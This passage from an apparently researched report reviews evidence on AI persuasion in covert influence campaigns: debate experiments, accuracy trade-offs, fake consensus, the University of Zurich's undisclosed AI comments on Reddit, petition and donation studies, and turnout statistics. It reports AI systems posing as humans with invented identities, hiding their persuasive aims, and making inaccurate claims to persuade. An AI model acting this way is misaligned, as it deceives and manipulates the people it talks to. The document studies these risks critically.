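| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, and the researchers had paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not make a statistically significant difference. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

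The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A 14-minute conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect that lasts for months. An operator who wanted a lasting change would probably have to contact people repeatedly.

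Exposing a campaign may not undo its effects. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, describes experiments on "belief echoes" by the political scientist Emily Thorson. She found that a false claim can keep affecting people's attitudes after they have read a correction and accepted that the claim is untrue.

### Why AI persuades, and what happens to accuracy

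The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much it wrote. It replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

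Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. This suggests, but does not prove, that participants responded to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was true. The comparison covers only 13 groups, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own.

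Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the other person felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Techniques that make an AI model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence had both effects, and the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A version that combined the most persuasive techniques moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, but nearly 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. One possible reason is that a model that needs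 dozens of facts runs out of good ones and begins to use doubtful ones.

The relationship does not always hold. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates in all three countries, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. A covert operator has less reason than a researcher to care about accuracy, because inaccurate claims appear to be only slightly less persuasive.

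These results apply less well to the fake accounts that most campaigns use. A comment under a news story is too short for 37 claims, and an account that wrote 294 words within a second would look suspicious. An operator who has to keep replies as short and slow as a person's loses much of the AI's advantage over a skilled human but, unlike a human debater, can still run many such conversations at once.

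### Why large and small effects can both be true

An experiment measures a message's effect on the people who receive it, whereas a study of a real campaign usually measures the effect across a population in which most people never noticed the campaign. Suppose that one person in 1,000 in an electorate of ten million has a long conversation with a campaign's AI. If those 10,000 people move by 12.9 points, the average for the electorate moves by about 0.013 points. If their shift has shrunk to 1.9 points some months later, the average is only about 0.002 points above where it started. To keep the average one point higher for that long, the campaign would need conversations with more than half of the electorate.

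Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who had agreed to talk and stayed for 14 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that people who would not volunteer for such a conversation may respond differently. Someone scrolling through X can ignore a stranger's reply in a second. The researchers suggest that, for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

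Competing messages also weaken a real campaign's effect. In an experiment, nobody argues the other side before the researchers measure opinions again. In 2016, Eady's respondents had about 25 posts from national news media in their feeds for each one from the Internet Research Agency. Even open campaigns with large budgets have little effect under these conditions. Eady and colleagues cite large field experiments in which targeted advertisements about gay rights and immigration moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is close to nothing.

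People's existing views affect persuasion both in experiments and on social media, but experiments give the persuader a better audience. A researcher can assign an AI to talk to opponents of a policy, whose views have plenty of room to move. A social media campaign mostly reaches people who already agree with it, and another post in favour of Trump is unlikely to move a strong Republican much further. Knowledge of the issue had a smaller influence. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

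A campaign that has little effect across a country can therefore still matter in a smaller setting. Shifting 200 people's views by two points each makes no difference to a national election, but it might matter in a village council, a small party's leadership contest, or a circle of acquaintances like the real activist's contacts inside Iran, with whom the MEK's agent talked on Telegram. Operators also have a better chance of persuading people about obscure subjects than about presidential candidates, because fewer people have firm views and there are fewer competing messages.

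### Whether a false majority changes minds

Many campaigns use fake accounts more to make an opinion look popular than to argue for it. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants were asked which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but several actors in the room agreed on a wrong one, and participants went along with them in about a third of the trials. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the actors only about a quarter as often. This suggests that a false majority's influence depends on unanimity, which is difficult to arrange on an open platform.

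In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether fake votes influence later votes on a real news site. They randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a single positive vote as soon as each was posted. Compared with untouched comments, these were 32 per cent more likely to get a positive vote from the next reader, and their final scores were 25 per cent higher on average. A fake negative vote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. One fake vote can therefore attract real ones, but the study measured comment ratings, not readers' beliefs about the subject.

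The closest evidence on political astroturfing comes from Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*. They showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments like those that fake accounts post under news articles. The comments changed some participants' opinions and made people less certain of their views. Warning participants beforehand helped only if the warning refuted the specific arguments they were about to read, and that protection did not last.

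The experiment does not separate the effect of the comments' arguments from the effect of how many people seemed to support them. To do that, researchers would have to show everyone the same arguments and vary only the apparent number of supporters. They would also have to include opposing comments from real users, as most discussions do. This evidence makes the danger that Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus plausible, but nobody has measured how much a swarm of AI accounts would add to it on a real platform.

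### The University of Zurich's test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closest to testing covert AI persuasion in a real setting. From November 2024 to March 2025, they deceived users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, by posting AI-written comments there. Users of the forum state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, which gave the researchers a public measure of success.

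The researchers used LLMs to write three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. The researchers said they checked each comment for harmful content before posting it.

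In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that about 18 per cent of the personalised comments, 17 per cent of the generic ones and 9 per cent of the third set won a delta. About 3 per cent of ordinary users' comments did, so the researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The small gap between the personalised and generic comments is consistent with most experiments on tailoring.

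The comparison with people is biased in the AI's favour, because ordinary comments on the forum include jokes, short questions and remarks that no one meant as a serious attempt to persuade, whereas each AI comment was a full argument. The forum's users had also asked others to change their minds, which makes them an unusual audience. A delta records what someone said at the time, and the researchers did not measure whether the change lasted. Some of the AI's success may have come from invented experiences rather than its arguments. Different accounts claimed to belong to a male survivor of rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

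None of the users had agreed to take part. The researchers broke the forum's rule that people must disclose AI-written comments, and their instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the test impossible, and that society needed to know the danger.

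The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish the study.

The moderators pointed to another way to use the forum. OpenAI had taken existing discussions, had its models write replies without posting them, and asked people to compare these with real users' replies. This method deceives nobody, but it measures how persuasive a reply seems to a paid judge and cannot show whether it would have changed the mind of the person who started the discussion.

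## Whether campaigns change what people do

People often agree with a cause but do nothing for it. Signing, giving, marching and voting take time, and sometimes money or courage, while holding an opinion takes almost none of these. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* contrasts "costly" giving with the "cheap talk" of stating an attitude. A campaign to mobilise people has to get them to accept the demands of acting, but it may not need to change anyone's mind.

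### Opinion without action, and action without opinion

Many changes of opinion don't change what people do. Suppose people vote for a policy if their support for it is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a campaign raises everyone's support by ten points. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 still votes against it, and someone who goes from 75 to 85 would have voted for it anyway. Only people who started between 40 and 50 change sides, and some of them won't vote.

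A campaign can also get people to act without changing their opinions. A reminder may be enough for someone who means to vote but forgets. An organiser can give willing people a time and a place, as the Internet Research Agency did for its 2016 rallies. Money works even on people who don't care about the cause, such as the recruits who liked TikTok videos for the "Wrong Number" scammers.

Social pressure can raise turnout more than a reminder can. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that listed which household members and neighbours had voted in earlier elections, and promised an updated list after the primary. The letter did not mention a candidate. Turnout was 37.8 per cent among people who got this letter and 29.7 per cent among those who got none.

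Fear more often keeps people from acting. In August 2020 two American political operatives, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, paid for about 85,000 automated phone calls, many of them to Black voters. On the calls, a woman who claimed to speak for a civil rights organisation made no argument about any candidate, but warned that police and debt collectors would use the records of people who voted by post.

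Researchers cannot ethically frighten voters to measure the effect on turnout, but they can test whether easing an existing fear raises it. Earlier research found that doubts about ballot secrecy lower turnout, and in two experiments, assurances that votes are secret raised turnout among recently registered nonvoters. *The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) reports that a similar letter sent in Mississippi in 2014 had no effect. Fear can therefore affect turnout, but how much probably depends heavily on the place.

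### Facebook's voting message

The best field evidence on mobilisation comes from open campaigns. These used little AI, apart from the statistical models that picked the audience for one of them. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) reported the largest in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million adult Facebook users saw a message at the top of their feeds that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had pressed it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,044 users saw the same message without the pictures of friends, and 613,096 saw no message.

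The researchers then looked up 6.3 million of these users in public voting records. The message with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17. The message without them had an estimated effect of 0.00, so the increase came from seeing friends who had voted, not from the information. The faces also raised the share of users who pressed the "I Voted" button by 2.08 points, over five times the effect on actual voting, so a study that relied on self-reports would have overstated the effect on turnout.

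Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 340,000 extra voters, about 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. Of these, 60,000 responded to the message directly. The other 280,000 were close friends of people who had seen it, and this part of the estimate is less secure. Each close friend who saw the message seemed to raise a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. That is only slightly above the range expected from chance: when the researchers reshuffled the data to remove any real effect, 95 per cent of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174.

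The researchers repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a direct effect of 0.24 points and estimates a total effect of 270,000 votes, again mostly through close friends. Two experiments with similar results are good evidence that an online message can get people to vote.

These results are weaker evidence about covert campaigns, because an operator with fake accounts cannot place a message at the top of every American's Facebook feed, and its personas are not close friends of the people they contact. The MEK's agent came closer to having a friend's influence by writing to a real activist's contacts under his name, but only over a small circle.

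### Canvassers and advertisements

Campaigns can get people to vote more easily than they can change whom they vote for. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments on whether post, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising affect which candidate Americans choose, and added nine original field studies run with a national canvassing organisation. In general elections, the average effect was zero in both sets. The best estimate from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months before an election won over one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

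Contact long before a general election did often change people's preferences at first, but the effect faded before they voted. Contact also worked in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow a party label. If covert campaigns follow the same pattern, they are more likely to work in a referendum or a party's internal contest than in a presidential election. Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on online advertising than on personal contact, but their best guess was that its effect was also zero. They also point out that campaigns can raise turnout, so a visit may lead someone to vote without changing their preference.

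A common objection to such experiments is that they test a single leaflet or advertisement, while real campaigns send hundreds. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) addressed this by studying a whole campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump in five closely fought states in 2020. It targeted voters whom its models rated as persuadable and who knew or cared relatively little about politics, but withheld the advertisements from a random control group of these voters. The researchers compared the voting records of 1,711,547 people in the targeted group, who received an average of 754 advertisements each, with those of 287,735 people in the control group.

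Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the targeted group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. This average may combine two small effects in opposite directions. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Donald Trump. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant (P = 0.036), but the fall among Trump's supporters was no larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

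*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* puts Acronym's spending at $4.46 per voter. The Russian advertisements on Facebook in 2016 cost about $150,000, which at that rate would have paid for the same treatment for about 34,000 people. A 0.4-point increase in turnout among them would be about 135 votes across the country. Aggarwal and colleagues call it implausible that this spending changed the election result through turnout. However, their comparison covers only the advertisements, and the Internet Research Agency reached far more people through unpaid posts.

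Advertisements can also attract a lot of attention without leading to action. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (2024) reports three randomised trials in Britain, two of them with advocacy organisations, of advertisements encouraging under-registered groups to register to vote. The advertisements reached many people and drew relatively high engagement, but did not increase registrations. The likes and clicks that operators report to a client may therefore be a poor guide to what people go on to do.

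### When an AI asks for a signature or a donation

Experiments with AI conversations have found much larger effects, though on easier actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had British adults chat with an AI for about seven minutes on average. The researchers had told the AI to get participants to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, without revealing this purpose. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants counted as having signed if they entered their names and email addresses on a petition page and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it.

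In the first study, with 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. It also increased donations to the organisation by 4.9 per cent of the bonus participants had received. In the second, which had 9,950 participants and used newer models, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points.

In the second study, the effect on action seems to have been more than twice as large as the effect on opinion, though the two were measured on scales that are not strictly comparable. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, while the share of people who signed it rose by 19.7 percentage points. The rise in signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

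The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first study, an AI that focused on facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other approaches, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second study, the factual approach raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight approaches. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the approaches raised it by 23.7.

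Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one study and eight in the other. A correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link could exist. Another finding better explains how the two effects could be unrelated. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had, so an AI could mobilise supporters without persuading anyone.

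Covert campaigns tend to reach people who already agree with them. A campaign that reached only strong supporters would look like a failure in a study of opinions, even if it had got many of them to act.

A study of donations had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.6, the AI that beat champion debaters in arguments about policy, also competed with 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity after a text conversation. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This lead of about three to one was larger than the roughly two to one lead AI had over professional canvassers on political attitudes. However, the fundraisers had to type,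 and their experience was presumably in speaking to people.

When the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect on giving from either kind of conversation. A movement that wants members needs a lasting effect, unlike a campaign that wants a single donation.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested both beliefs and actions in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided cards, then could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus. The AI could change both beliefs and behaviour, but results varied by country and subject. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. In the part about public policy, the petition always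 matched the participant's final view, so only those who ended up on the AI's side could sign for that side. The signing rate there partly measures the change in belief, so the two are harder to separate than in the British study.

### From the survey to the ballot box

Voting is harder to influence than signing a form that is already on the screen, and experiments with AI have mostly measured only what people intend to do. In the American part of the Nature study of chatbots in three elections, participants said how likely they were to vote for each candidate, according to Nature Asia. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that an AI voter guide increased the stated intention to vote among 2,474 people in California and Texas. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, reports that a neutral chatbot raised young Americans' knowledge of where the parties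 stood on the issues they cared about by about 13 points, but had little effect on their party preference or voting intention. In Facebook's 2010 experiment, the effect on claimed voting was several times the effect on real voting, so a rise in intentions may lead to a much smaller rise in voting.

Participants in all these experiments had also agreed to talk to a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to find people who would do so outside a survey. They advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than one in 100) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If those 73 had responded as strongly as participants in the second petition study, there would have been about 14 extra signatures.

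Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary advertising. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that a chatbot keeps all of the effect it has in a survey, while an advertisement keeps only 1 per cent, the lowest guess from 12 experts. With the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, advertising would cost about $7 per voter persuaded. The figures are also based on changes in survey answers about immigration policy, not on votes.

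A covert operator could avoid the cost of advertising by writing to people who do not know they are talking to an AI. In one of Chen's experiments, the chatbot sometimes claimed to be human, but this made it no more persuasive. Posing as a person probably helps mainly because more people reply.

### Actions that need few people

A harassment campaign can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. A few dozen accounts can fill one person's replies with abuse, and the campaign succeeds if that person stops posting, reporting or testifying.

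Surveys suggest that online abuse silences some of its targets and some bystanders. In a 2020 global survey of journalists by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, nearly three-quarters of the women who responded had experienced online violence, 30 per cent said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media, and 20 per cent said they had withdrawn from all online interaction. In a 2017 poll for Amnesty International in eight countries, about a third of the women who had suffered online abuse said they had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27 per cent of American adults said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed.

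These figures cover abuse of every kind, and most of it probably didn't come from covert campaigns. They also depend on what people remember and choose to report. Journalists who had suffered severe abuse may have been more likely to answer UNESCO's survey, and those who had left the profession may never have received it.

Evidence from what people posted is more mixed. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) studied Saudi Arabia's imprisonment of prominent online critics, a much harsher measure than harassment. The critics wrote less against the government after their release, but their followers did not fall silent, and some became more critical. In the Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in February 2026, operators described attacking two accounts on X, and both were still active when OpenAI checked. Intimidation can therefore silence its target without suppressing the target's opinion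 among other people, and sometimes it does not silence the target either.

Mass reporting is an attempt to get a platform to silence a user by filing complaints from many accounts. It can succeed without changing public opinion, because only the platform's decision matters. In December 2021 Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against critics of the government. Outsiders usually can't tell how often mass reporting works, because platforms seldom explain whether complaints led to a restriction.

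A staged event can work with a handful of people if journalists cover it. In late October 2023, about three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, some 250 blue Stars of David appeared on buildings in and around Paris. Many people took them for antisemitic graffiti, and the national news soon covered the story. Police arrested a Moldovan couple who said someone had paid them. The French government reported that 1,095 automated accounts linked to Doppelgänger had posted about the stars 2,589 times. Dark Clark's school events in Peru also gave the press a few real acts to photograph.

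The evidence that these actions took place is much better than the evidence of their effects. The stars appeared on walls and in newspapers, but nobody measured how many people they frightened or turned against one another. French journalists would probably have covered them without help from fake accounts.

### How many people a study needs

To find out whether a campaign raised turnout, a researcher would ideally give its messages to one random group, withhold them from another and compare how many people vote. The smaller the effect, the larger the groups have to be:

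n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are turnout without and with the campaign. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so a study of a campaign that had no effect would report one only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so a study would detect a real effect of this size four times in five.

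For a rise from 50 to 50.3 per cent, the first part of the formula is about 7.85, the part in square brackets is almost exactly 0.5, and the squared difference is 0.003², or 0.000009. This gives about 436,000 people in each group. Halving the effect would quadruple that number.

| Turnout without the campaign | Turnout with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
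| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% | 50.3% | 436,000 |
| 50% | 50.1% | 3.9 million |

A study of about 180 people could detect an effect as large as the AI's on petitions, but almost no study is large enough to detect effects as small as those in the Facebook experiments. A survey of 1,500 people, half of whom had received a campaign's messages, could reliably detect only a difference of about seven percentage points or more.

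Even Facebook's data were barely enough to detect an effect on turnout. In 2012 Jones and colleagues matched about 15 million users to voting records, but only 150,139 of them were in the group that got neither form of the message. The simple comparison gave a rise in turnout of 0.17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.40, which includes zero. The estimate rose to 0.24 points and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010.

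A covert campaign is much harder to study because its operator does not withhold messages from a random group, and investigators rarely have a full list of who received them. If they must study a whole community in which only one person in ten saw the campaign, an effect of 0.3 points on those people averages 0.03 points across the community. Detecting the smaller effect would take 100 times as many people, or about 44 million in each group.

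### Close elections

An effect too small to detect can still decide an election. Bond and colleagues give the example of Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes and so won the presidency. Suppose a covert campaign reached 200,000 supporters of one candidate in a state that close and raised their turnout by 0.3 percentage points. It would produce 600 extra votes, more than Bush's margin.

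Nobody could detect a 0.3-point change in turnout in one part of one state's electorate from the election results, because turnout also changes for many other reasons. In American midterm elections, it rose from 37.2 per cent in 2006 to 37.8 per cent in 2010. A special study would hardly help. If researchers compared 10,000 of the campaign's targets with 10,000 similar people, they would have about a 7 per cent chance of finding a significant effect, compared with 5 per cent if the campaign had done nothing. Either result would leave them almost as uncertain as before.

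This uncertainty gives no more reason to believe that a campaign swung an election than that it didn't, though people sometimes treat it as evidence that one did. The campaign may have had no effect, or may have put off more of its own side's voters than it mobilised. When the margin is 537 votes, a rainstorm, a confusing ballot paper or a local candidate's door-knocking could also have decided the result, and their effects would be just as hard to detect.

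To show that a campaign changed an election's result, investigators need to know how many voters received its messages, which side those voters were on, and how much effect similar messages had in an experiment large enough to measure it. Multiplying these gives a range of votes to compare with the winning margin. A court can annul an election because of illegal methods, as Romania's did, without making that calculation. For most covert campaigns, investigators don't even know how many voters received the messages, because they can only count views.
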